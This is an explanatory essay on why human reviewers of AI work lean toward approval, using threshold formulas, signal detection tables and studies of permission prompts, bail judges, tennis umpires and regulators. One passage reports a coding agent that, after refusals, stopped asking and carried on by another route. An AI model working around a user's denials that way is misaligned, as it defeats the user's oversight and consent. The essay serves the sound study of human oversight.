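# Why human reviewers of AI lean toward approval, and how incentives can correct it

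## Human approval of AI work and what makes it too lenient

Under human approval, an AI system's action or recommendation takes effect only after a person, called the reviewer, approves it. Courts, hospitals, banks and software firms use versions of this arrangement, and the European Union's AI Act lists human oversight among its requirements for high-risk systems. A common complaint is that reviewers approve too easily. One explanation is that their incentives favor approval, because a rejection makes trouble for the reviewer the same day, while the damage from a bad approval appears months later or falls on somebody else.

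Permission prompts are probably the most frequent form of review. When an AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps) is about to take an action such as running a command or deleting a file, the software pauses for the user to allow or refuse it. Products differ in how often they pause. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini CLI, in its restricted mode, prompts before every action, while OpenAI's Codex prompts only when an action would reach outside its sandbox (a walled-off working area).

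Code review comes later, when the agent has finished a change and a developer reads it before it joins the shared code. The change is usually submitted as a "pull request", a proposal that others can comment on. The coding agent Devin stops for this kind of review, after an earlier stop for its plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that developers merge pull requests co-written by AI faster than purely human ones, with fewer comments and reviews. Reviewers could be more lenient with the AI's changes, or those changes could be simpler.

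Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check a language model's grading of exam answers, and told them that university rules required a human check. The experts had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer.

Approving a model's release involves far fewer decisions, but each is much larger. Before the launch, an executive or a committee at the AI company reviews the safety tests and signs off. Suppose that a week before the launch date, the tests turn up a result that nobody can explain. Withholding approval would delay a product that hundreds of colleagues have worked on, but granting it would cover everything the model later does for its users.

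In all of these settings, approving means letting the AI's output stand, whatever its effect on people, so a reviewer can be lenient toward the AI and harsh toward a person in the same decision. For example, a lecturer who confirms an AI's failing grade is approving the AI's work, and so is an insurance reviewer who signs an automated denial of a claim.

### Why an approval rate proves nothing alone

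A wrong approval lets through an item that the reviewer should have stopped. A wrong denial stops an item that should have gone through. The approval rate is the share of all reviewed items that the reviewer lets through, and the catch rate is the share of harmful or mistaken items that the reviewer stops. People often quote the first as if it revealed the second. Take 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and four reviewers:

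| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful requests stopped | Wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 99% | 10 | 0 |
| Denies 30 at random | 97% | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average |
| Denies the 10 harmful ones and 20 harmless ones | 97% | 10 | 20 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer who denies 3% of requests at random would catch 0.3 of 10 harmful requests on average, while another reviewer with the same approval rate could catch all 10. When harm is rare, careful reviewers also approve most requests, so the 97% approval rate for permission prompts reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is consistent with both careful and careless users.

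A catch rate is harder to measure because someone has to know which items were bad. Researchers usually solve this by planting known errors in the review queue. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, did this with expert reviewers, who disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. Both figures matter because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

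Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates sensitivity from the criterion, which the pair of figures mixes together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) defines both for AI oversight. Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells flawed recommendations from sound ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer needs before rejecting one. The random denier in the table has no sensitivity, so asking that person to deny more would mostly produce more wrong denials. Strictly, "too lenient" describes a reviewer's criterion, meaning that the reviewer sees some sign of trouble and approves the item anyway.

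### The argument from incentives

The case for expecting such leniency has three premises.

1. A denial costs the reviewer promptly.
2. The harm of a wrong approval reaches the reviewer late, in part or never.
3. Reviewers respond to the costs they bear themselves.

Therefore reviewers approve more than their organisation would want.

The burden in the first premise is the delay, extra work, complaints and conflict that a denial can bring. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115. One interviewee, with three hours left to deliver, said "I'm not going to read anything." Another often approved without much thought because of a rush to finish. About a fifth of the respondents who answered the permission questions said they approve by default. A denial may also achieve little. After one developer refused several requests from Codex,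 the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the developer could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and part of what they describe is the effort of reading, which a developer makes whether they then approve or deny, while the premise requires a burden specific to denying.

The second premise holds better in some settings than in others. A developer who lets an agent delete files on their own laptop may find out within a minute. If the agent leaks a customer database, the customers bear most of the harm, and a flaw in approved code may surface after the reviewer has changed jobs. In the survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. They may be guarding against harm to themselves, but the result is equally consistent with ordinary caution about risky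 commands.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the reviewer bears a larger share of the harm from denials than of the harm from wrong approvals. Organisations dislike delay too, and would not want a reviewer who ignores it. If the reviewer instead bore a larger share of the harm from wrong approvals, the same reasoning would predict too many denials. A reviewer can lean either way without laziness or bad faith, just by noticing which decisions bring complaints.

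### Other reasons for a high approval rate

Poor motivation is only one reason oversight can fail. Faas and colleagues adopt an existing list of four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control (which an exhausted overseer may lack) and the intention to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise lists bad interfaces, short viewing times and gaps in attention, motivation and training as separate obstacles to noticing a problem. Reviewers' lean toward approval could therefore come from any of these problems rather than from poor incentives, or the approvals could simply be correct.

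Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and who can override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random. More disagreement from those judges would mean worse decisions. Comparing a reviewer's decisions with the truth, through planted errors or an independent re-examination of a random sample, can show whether the reviewer approves too much. If the reviewer stops nearly all the bad items, the approval rate needs no further explanation.

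If reviewers approve wrongly because they lack information, showing them the evidence should reduce wrong approvals even when their pay and workload stay the same. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports this pattern for agent requests. Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers the evidence. Adding a summary of what the action would bring about lowered them further, though with wide uncertainty. Ordinary prompts often show very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. It found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. Uninformative prompts figured in 31 of them and automatic approval in 80. In the automatic approval cases, users had turned prompts off to avoid hundreds of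 them per session, which is much closer to a problem of incentives than of missing information.

Experience can help reviewers judge correctly when the AI is wrong, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI suggestion attached. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly and the very experienced ones 45.5%.

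The radiologists' result does not establish automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it. Showing that requires keeping the advice fixed and changing only its supposed source. The same paper describes a study in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label, so people may follow bad advice because it is advice, whatever its source. They do not always follow it, however. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the US public switched to an AI's wrong answer in 9% of trials, and rejecting correct advice was the more common mistake.

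Reviewers can wrongly approve AI work just because errors are rare, even when rejecting it would cause them no trouble. In what psychologists call the prevalence effect, people searching for something uncommon too often say it isn't there. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students took part for course credit, and nobody complained if they answered "cancerous". When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote of seven students did even worse than a single student, because pooling judgments amplifies an error that most of the group makes.

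The matching test changes how often reviewers see a bad item but keeps the rewards the same. Epping and colleagues ran a similar test on a medical labelling platform. They kept the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20% and raised it from 20% to 50% in the practice images, which came with feedback. Workers then missed fewer cancerous cells. But the practice images also determined their leaderboard rewards, so the change affected incentives too. The students' result is therefore clearer evidence that rarity alone can make reviewers miss bad items.

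People pay less attention to a prompt after seeing it many times. This habituation would lead reviewers to approve the same dangerous request more often late in a session than early. Anthropic found this pattern among paid testers, who blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though tiredness or a wish to be done could also explain the drop. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed described becoming habituated, saying that the requests kept looking similar and "after that, I stopped caring".

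These causes may also strengthen one another over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It starts from an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when the machine fails. The paper argues that agents make this worse because users must supervise them while finishing their own tasks, and the plans, tool calls and reasoning arrive faster than anyone can read them. Users fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will follow its plan or that code which passes its tests is correct, and without practice they lose the skill they would need to do better.

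Reviewers' approvals can also affect later AI systems, because companies train and evaluate models partly on users' reactions. If a tired reviewer accepts a fluent plan and the company counts that as success, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if no one intends it. The next reviewer then has less to go on. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as potential. Their case combines findings on older automation, chatbots and essay writing with developers' accounts of working with agents, but includes no direct evidence that the loop has occurred. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This makes the reviewer's job harder, but finding out whether people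 can still learn it will require studies that follow the same reviewers for months.

Their account and the incentive argument differ on how soon a change in rewards could help. A reviewer who approves because denial is unpleasant could improve immediately, but one who has lost the skill to judge the work could not.

### When only the rewards change

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tested whether incentives change people's behaviour when the task, the AI and the information stay the same. They had 180 people classify distorted images. Each person saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned a flat sum for every correct answer. Two others earned less per correct answer plus a bonus for solving images correctly on their own, either on every image or only where the AI was unsure. The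 first group accepted the AI's answer outright about 50% of the time, while the other two did so 13% and 20% of the time, respectively.

That strongly supports the third premise, but accuracy barely moved. Some participants pressed "solve" and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus, so outright acceptance fell further than actual dependence on the AI did. The bonus also rewarded independent work, and no participant faced a complaint for saying no. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants that is closer to the first premise. People were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took a little extra effort, which accepting them did not.

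A lack of incentive to check may explain some of what researchers have called automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four of the others used experts on work that resembled their own. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check. Experts also know more, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of incentives from that of skill.

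The closest thing to a clean test outside the laboratory comes from bail hearings in Kentucky. Judges there could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The scoring method did not change, so judges who had been using the scores learned nothing new about the defendant. Yet decisions without money bail rose by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off, even after allowing for judges who had previously ignored the scores. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, interprets this as a change in liability, since a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a new offence. The results fit this interpretation, but judges might also have taken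 the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted, and it is impossible to tell from bail decisions alone whether they were obeying the state or protecting themselves.

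## How a reviewer's own costs set the point of denial

In Albright's model of those bail hearings, a judge compares the blowback from releasing a defendant who then offends with the blowback from detaining one, weighting each by its likelihood. A company and the reviewer it employs can weigh an AI agent's request the same way, but because they face different costs, they may deny it at different probabilities of harm.

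### The organisation's threshold

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the damage it would do, and D the cost of blocking a harmless one. Approving the request costs the organisation pH on average. Denying it costs (1 − p)D, because a denial loses something only if the request was harmless. The organisation should therefore deny when pH > (1 − p)D, which rearranges to:

p > D / (D + H)

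The right-hand side is the organisation's denial threshold. Suppose an agent asks to run a command on a live database. Blocking the command would cost $100 in delay and rework if it is harmless, and running it would destroy data worth $10,000 if it is harmful. The threshold is then 100 / 10,100, or about 1%.

With a threshold this low, most of the correct denials will look like mistakes afterwards. If a command has a 10% chance of doing harm, approving it costs $1,000 on average and denying it costs $90, so the company should deny it, even though nine out of ten such commands would have done no harm.

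Medicine has used the same rule for decades. *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* credits Pauker and Kassirer with the "treatment threshold", the probability of illness at which treating a patient and not treating are equally good. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) derive the same expression for people who decide without an algorithm's recommendation, and use it as the baseline for their model of people who receive one. The threshold depends on whose losses count. If $9,000 of the damage in the database example fell on customers and the company ignored it, the company's threshold would rise to about 9%, before any reviewer was involved.

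### The reviewer's threshold

A denial causes the reviewer an amount of friction, d, even when the denial is correct, because a prevented harm leaves no record. If a reviewer blocks a command that would have destroyed data, the data remain intact and colleagues remember only the delay.

A wrong approval costs the reviewer h, but only if somebody traces the harm back, which happens with probability q. The cost also arrives late, so the reviewer gives it less weight, multiplying it by a factor δ between 0 and 1. Approving therefore costs the reviewer pqδh on average, and the reviewer denies when this exceeds d:

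p > d / (qδh)

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so d can be set at 1. If h is 50, q is 0.1 and δ is 0.8, then qδh is 4 and the reviewer's threshold is 1/4, or 25%. For the command with a 10% chance of harm, approval costs the reviewer 0.4 and denial costs 1. The reviewer therefore approves, which costs the company $910 more on average than denial would. The same conflict arises for every request with a chance of harm between 1% and 25%. Approving any of these requests is wrong given what the reviewer knew, although most of the approvals will do no damage.

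If q falls to 0.02, qδh is only 0.8 and the threshold is 125%. No probability is that high, so the reviewer never denies anything, even a request that is certain to do harm. This result depends on the reviewer losing something even when a denial is correct. In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, a person who overrides the algorithm incurs an extra penalty only if the override is a mistake. That penalty can push the threshold close to 100% but never past it, so a person who was sure of the harm would still stop it. Which model fits a workplace better depends on whether anyone there can tell that a denial was correct.

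The table changes the starting numbers, one at a time except in the last row.

| Change | Reviewer's denial threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Chance of tracing a wrong approval falls from 10% to 2% | Never denies |
| Chance of tracing rises to 50% | 5% |
| Friction of a denial halves | 12.5% |
| Correct denials cost nothing | 20% |
| Delay no longer matters (δ = 1) | 20% |
| Tracing at 50%, friction halved and correct denials free | 2.4% |

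If reviewers lose nothing by denying a harmful request, they lose d only when they deny a harmless one. The expected loss from denying is then (1 − p)d, and the threshold becomes d / (d + qδh), or 1/5. The gain is small because a request near the threshold is probably harmless, so the reviewer would usually still lose d by denying it.

For the reviewer's point of denial to match the company's 1%, a wrong approval would have to cost the reviewer about 100 times as much on average as a denial, which is the ratio the company faces. In the starting example, the reviewer's ratio is 4. A higher salary would not change that ratio unless the reviewer could lose the salary over a wrong approval.

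In the formula, making the penalty five times larger has the same effect as making detection five times more likely, but people may not respond that way. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* reports an experiment in which mild but frequent punishment led to more avoidance than severe but rare punishment. This favours raising the chance of detection (q) over raising the penalty (h), though the experiment did not involve review tasks.

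Delay may matter less than the argument from incentives suggests. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, studied speeding tickets in a Czech town where some reached drivers within days and others only after weeks or months, partly because the timing was deliberately randomised. After a ticket, drivers became 34 to 44% less likely to speed, and the study detected no reliable difference between prompt and late tickets. Dušek and Traxler also surveyed economists and criminologists, who had predicted that delay would weaken the effect. But all of these drivers eventually got a ticket. If damage appears two years after a reviewer's approval, the bigger problem is probably that nobody will connect the two, which belongs under q in the formula.

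The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes p is known. It also leaves out the effort of checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that even a perfectly rational worker can check too little when their stakes differ from the institution's.

### Telling good from bad and being ready to say no

A real reviewer must estimate p from what is on the screen. Signal detection theory models this by assigning each request an amount of visible evidence of harm. Harmful requests show more evidence on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence above which the reviewer denies a request.

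*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the formula for the best criterion, which for a given d′ depends on how common each kind of item is and on the payoffs for right and wrong answers. A change in the reviewer's payoffs can therefore move the criterion without changing d′. To estimate the effect, suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, that the evidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, and that the company's costs are the same as in the database example.

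| Sensitivity (d′) | Denies above | Harmful requests stopped | Wrong denials | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 8.4 | 158 | $31,600 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.3 | 3 | $77,600 |
| 4 | 1% | 9.8 | 23 | $4,500 |
| 4 | 25% | 8.7 | 2 | $13,200 |

With a d′ of 2, moving the threshold from 1% to 25% cuts the catch rate from 84% to 23%, even though the reviewer is just as perceptive. With a d′ of 4, the same poor incentives still leave a catch rate of 87%, because few requests fall between the two thresholds. Better evidence or training can therefore limit the damage from bad incentives. The table also shows that if the less perceptive reviewer applied the company's threshold, they would wrongly deny 158 requests, each of which would keep somebody waiting.

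In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply this framework to people who look for errors in an AI's output. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors, and point out that someone must choose a standard of fairness before measuring how well people detect unfairness. The paper is conceptual and gives examples of how the task, the system and the person may affect sensitivity and the readiness to report an error.

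Accuracy alone may not reveal a change in the criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that two designs of AI support could lead to equal performance while changing how much evidence people required, and that experts in the subject were also affected. *Beyond Accuracy* measured a similar shift in five language models that checked another model's recommendations. The checkers rejected 60% of correct recommendations that came with a detailed account of how the other model had verified them, compared with 39% of those without one. They caught almost every error either way, and d′ changed little.

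The extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a missed error costs much more than a false alarm. Half of the recommendations in that test were flawed, and *Beyond Accuracy* calculates that the suspicious checkers would break even if a missed error cost about 15 times as much as a false alarm. If only 1% were flawed, the same error rates would raise that figure to about 1,500 times.

A reviewer may also have good reason to set a different criterion for each recommendation. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a person working with an automated classifier, whose best strategy is to require less evidence for whichever answer the classifier gave. A reviewer is therefore right to lean somewhat toward a reliable AI's answer, and only the lean beyond that needs to be explained by incentives or bias.

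### Officials who face correction

Professional tennis lets us see how personal consequences move a decision-maker's criterion, although there people make the calls and a machine can overturn them. From 2006, players could challenge a line call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system then showed where the ball had landed on a stadium screen. Overturning a mistaken "in" call usually settles the point, but a mistaken "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players can dispute that decision too.

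*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 matches before the change with 589 after it. Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls up to 20 mm inside it. Officials had shifted toward calling balls "in", which was less troublesome to reverse. Their overall error rate within 100 mm of the line did not rise, and may have fallen slightly.

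Players' challenges corrected 34% of the mistaken "in" calls and only 22% of the mistaken "out" calls. If officials had cared only about how often they were overturned, they should have shifted toward calling "out" more often, but they shifted toward "in". So if personal costs explain the shift, an overturned "out" call must have been considerably more unpleasant than an overturned "in" call, enough for its high h to outweigh its low q in the reviewer's formula.

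Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so something else may explain the shift. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they observed both with and without challenges, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically clear. But changes within matches fit the original finding. After a reversal, officials became less likely to repeat the kind of mistake that had just embarrassed them, and they reacted more strongly when that mistake was an "out" call.

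A similar case has since come from baseball. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed more than four million pitches, including those from 2026, when Major League Baseball first let players challenge the umpire's ball and strike calls. Umpires shifted the edge of their called zone toward the machine's by more than earlier trends would suggest, while the consistency of their calls mostly stayed on trend. This is consistent with a change in criterion without a change in sensitivity, but the league also redefined the strike zone that year. After being overturned, umpires adjusted their calls near the relevant edge, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game.

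### Pride, duty and fear of scandal

Almog and colleagues learned from a leading official that Hawk-Eye's measurements were not used in officials' performance evaluations for the first couple of years. Any personal consequences in that period were therefore largely embarrassment and argument. This supports the premise that people respond to consequences they bear themselves, but it also exposes a weakness in the argument from incentives. If embarrassment can influence people, so can conscience and professional pride, which could make a reviewer deny a request that friction alone would lead them to approve. Some loan officers, for instance, have screened applicants carefully even when their pay depended only on the volume of loans.

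Medical researchers have already included such feelings in a threshold for treatment. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* replaces the benefits and harms of treatment with two kinds of regret, one for failing to give a necessary treatment and one for giving a harmful one. A doctor who dreads failing to treat more than causing harm will treat at a lower probability of illness.

For a reviewer, let m be the guilt of having approved something harmful. Guilt does not require anyone else to trace the mistake, so as a simplification m stands outside q and δ, and the threshold becomes:

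p > d / (qδh + m)

With the earlier numbers, an m of 6 lowers the threshold from 25% to 10%. Lowering it to the company's 1% requires an m of about 96, so the reviewer would have to mind a harmful approval nearly a hundred times as much as the friction of one denial. That is plausible for a nurse who pictures a patient's death, but much less so for a developer who pictures a corrupted log file. Satisfaction at having prevented harm belongs in the same place as m, provided the reviewer can be confident there was harm to prevent.

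A reviewer denies a request when p(qδh + m) is greater than d, so conscience, m, has the most effect when harm is likely. At q = 0.02, a reviewer who would otherwise approve a request that is certain to cause a disaster needs an m only slightly above 0.2 to deny it. If the same disaster has a 2% chance of happening, m must be above 49. Decent people may therefore refuse plainly harmful requests and still approve a long series of small risks that their employer would want them to stop.

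A sense of duty can also push toward approval. A reviewer who takes pride in being helpful or feels loyal to a team with a deadline suffers more from each denial, which raises d. *The threshold model revisited* notes that doctors act both above and below the thresholds that standard decision theory prescribes, so their personal motives, whatever they are, do not all bias them in the same direction.

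Reviewers also fear that a wrong approval will cause a scandal, which is unlikely but would hurt them badly. Suppose a harmful approval has a 1% chance of ending the reviewer's career, and the reviewer minds losing that career as much as the friction of 10,000 denials. That adds 100 to the denominator and brings the threshold for denial to just under 1%, about where the company wants it. If the chance were 5%, the threshold would be about 0.2%, and the reviewer would block many requests that the company wanted approved.

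Public anger over a case can make even decision-makers who had no part in it stricter. Albright cites a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, and suggests that judges may then expect more scrutiny of lenient decisions. Fear of scandal can also discourage reviewers from overriding an AI. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail killed someone, partly because the bail decision had gone against a risk assessment. A reviewer who overrides an AI has nobody to share the blame with, so fear of scandal would best prevent wrong approvals when reviewers cannot blame the AI for them.

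The formula also implies that outside incentives matter most to people with the least inner motivation. Raising the chance of tracing from 10% to 50% lowers the point of denial from 25% to 5% for a reviewer with no conscience, but only from 1% to about 0.9% for one whose m is 96. *What Deters Crime?* reports a similar pattern for four of the seven offences it asked about, including speeding and bribing an officer. For those four, the threat of legal punishment deterred people more when their conscience objected less. These results rest on what people said they would do, and they may have described themselves as better behaved than they are.

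Reviewers' inner motivation may change when an organisation changes their work or pay. Holstein and colleagues cite evidence that this motivation interacts with financial rewards, and that working with AI can improve people's performance while undermining their motivation. A company that relies on its reviewers' pride could weaken that pride by having them approve an AI's work all day.

This explanation risks covering too much, since some value of m or d will fit almost any decision after the fact. The argument from incentives makes a testable prediction only about changes. If a company halves the friction of a denial for a random half of its reviewers, and the requests stay the same, those reviewers should start to deny at a lower probability of harm. If they do not, either friction was not holding them back or their own standards already outweighed it.

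## Which mistakes come back to the reviewer

In the reviewer's formula, the reviewer stopped rejecting anything when the chance of a wrong approval being traced fell from 10% to 2%. That chance depends on who notices a mistake and whether they have any reason to report it. Economists have studied this problem in public officials, who spend much of their time approving and denying requests and hear about some of their mistakes far more often than others.

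### Clients who complain only when denied

In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003), the economist Canice Prendergast models an official who decides whether a client gets a benefit. The client wants the benefit whether or not they qualify, just as a suspect wants to go free whether guilty or innocent.

1. The official examines the case and reaches a view, which is correct with probability a.
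2. The official approves or denies the benefit.
3. The client, who knows the truth, complains about a wrong denial. After a wrong approval, the client keeps quiet.
4. Superiors investigate a share c of the complaints and a share u of the approvals, about which nobody has complained. An investigation always reveals the truth, and the official pays a penalty for any mistake it uncovers.

Suppose the official believes that the client does not qualify. Denying the benefit is a mistake with probability 1 − a, and the client will then complain, so the chance of a penalty is (1 − a)c. Approving it is a mistake with probability a, but no complaint follows, so the chance of a penalty is au. The official will deny honestly only if:

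(1 − a)c ≤ au

Superiors who wanted only to correct mistakes cheaply would often break this condition. They would investigate nearly every complaint, because each one points to a real mistake, but most approvals are correct and hardly worth checking. In Prendergast's main example, the cost of investigating rises with the square of how often superiors do it, and they would investigate every complaint and a share of approvals equal to the official's error rate, 1 − a. If an official who is right 60% of the time believes a case should be denied, denying it carries a 40% chance of a penalty and approving it a 24% chance. Even an official who is right 90% of the time would do slightly better to approve, with a 9% chance of a penalty instead of 10%.

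Prendergast derives four responses from an organisation that wants honest denials, and each one costs something. The organisation ignores some legitimate complaints, which leaves clients without a benefit they deserve. It also checks more approvals than their error rate justifies, which uses up investigators' time on sound decisions. Solving the example for 100 clients, half of whom qualify, and an official who is right 60% of the time gives these numbers:

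| Per 100 clients | Cheapest monitoring, if officials were honest anyway | Monitoring that makes honesty pay |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints investigated | 20 of 20 | 15.8 of 20 |
| Approvals checked | 20 of 50 | 26.3 of 50 |
| Wrong denials left in place | 0 | 4.2 |
| Wrong approvals left in place | 12 | 9.5 |

Superiors now carry out 42 investigations instead of 40, but they correct 26 mistakes instead of 28. Oversight also becomes biased against clients. Superiors reverse more approvals and fewer denials, so 55 clients end up with the benefit instead of 62. The remaining response is to wait for more evidence, which makes an official surer of a denial and less afraid of a complaint, but also makes clients who qualify wait.

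Oddly, superiors should therefore ignore more of the complaints about their worst officials. They need to ignore only about 1% of complaints about an official who is right 90% of the time, compared with 21% for the official in the table. An organisation could avoid this by dropping the penalty, but its officials would then have no reason to examine cases carefully.

Prendergast found signs of the same temptation in the Los Angeles Police Department, where making an arrest is like denying a request and letting a suspect go is like approving it. In 1998, after a scandal over its anti-gang squad, the department began to investigate every complaint against an officer and to punish more officers. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* reports that complaints rose from 1,912 in 1997 to 5,280 in 1999, and that narcotics arrests fell by half between 1998 and 2001. The model predicts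 that officers would give up this kind of arrest, since nobody complains when an officer ignores a drug sale. Shootings by and at officers fell too, by 45% in 1998, so officers may have been showing some of the restraint that the reformers wanted. The figures compare the department only with its own past, and the scandal itself could have changed how officers worked.

As Prendergast acknowledges, the model fits best where the people harmed by a wrong approval don't know about it or are too disorganised to object. A burglary victim, by contrast, can complain that the police let the burglar go. In a companion paper, *Consumers and Agency Problems* (2002), Prendergast finds that complaints improve decisions when clients want the same thing as the organisation, and can make them worse when they don't. Developers who work with a coding agent have good reason to report an approved change that breaks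 their own program, but much less reason to report one that exposes somebody else's data.

### Officials who want to avoid criticism

Officials may give in even when nobody can penalise them. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007), the economist Clare Leaver models a regulator who can be tough on a company, by opening a review that might cut its prices, or generous, by leaving the prices alone. The regulator wants to decide correctly, but also wants colleagues and future employers to think well of their judgment. Only the regulator knows how good that judgment is.

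The company makes it known that it will publicise tough decisions that turn out to be wrong and stay silent about generous ones. Able regulators don't mind, because their tough decisions are usually right. Less able regulators are more likely to embarrass themselves, so they sometimes leave prices alone when their evidence justifies a review. They can't do this every time, because then only able regulators would be tough, and a single tough decision would make anyone look able.

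The direction of the lean depends entirely on which mistakes the company publicises. If it publicised only generous mistakes, the less able regulators would become too tough. If outsiders learned about both kinds of mistake, or neither, the lean would disappear.

Leaver tested the model on 99 electric utilities in 39 US states between 1982 and 1990, against the rival theory that utilities bribe or otherwise "capture" their regulators. Commissioners with long terms have more time to build a corrupt relationship but less need to worry about their next job. When a utility's costs fall, these commissioners should open fewer reviews if the capture theory is right, and more if fear of criticism deters reviews. Leaver found that they opened more. Moving from a five-year term to a six-year term raised the chance of a review by about 12 percentage points for utilities whose costs had fallen most,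 and made no difference for those whose costs had risen most. An extra year was also associated with a saving of roughly $20 a year for the average household.

This evidence is indirect because the records often don't show whether the commission or the utility asked for a review. Only five states changed their terms during the period, so most of the comparison is between states that may differ in other ways. Still, those five states fit the same pattern. They mostly shortened their terms, and the share of their utilities facing a new review fell from 64% to 5%, compared with a fall from 57% to 25% in states that kept long terms.

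### How the harm of a wrong approval gets lost

The $20 is a good example of harm that never comes back to the official. A household that overpays by that much is unlikely to study the utility's accounts, even though the utility collects the money from every customer. Many states have tried to fix this by paying public advocates to represent consumers. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) count 33 states that have created such advocates since the early 1970s, with the right to intervene in reviews and appeal decisions. Approving an AI system can also spread small harms across many people. If a company releases a model that gives slightly worse financial advice to millions of people, few of them could show how much money they lost because of it.

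Even a mistake that causes severe harm may not come back to the reviewer if the harm appears years later. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* followed drugs for rare diseases that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1999 and 2018. Of these, 14.5% later had a severe safety event, usually a new or stronger boxed warning, and the first came an average of 4.0 years after approval. Most of the drugs with a severe event had carried a boxed warning from the start, so approving them was not necessarily a mistake. But a reviewer who did make a mistake could easily have left before the first event.

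Tracing mistakes back to old approvals also takes staff. The FDA cut about 3,500 jobs in April 2025, and according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a division that handled reports of side effects lost between 75% and 90% of its people. If the agency handles fewer reports, q falls for every drug already on the market, including those whose reviewers were careless.

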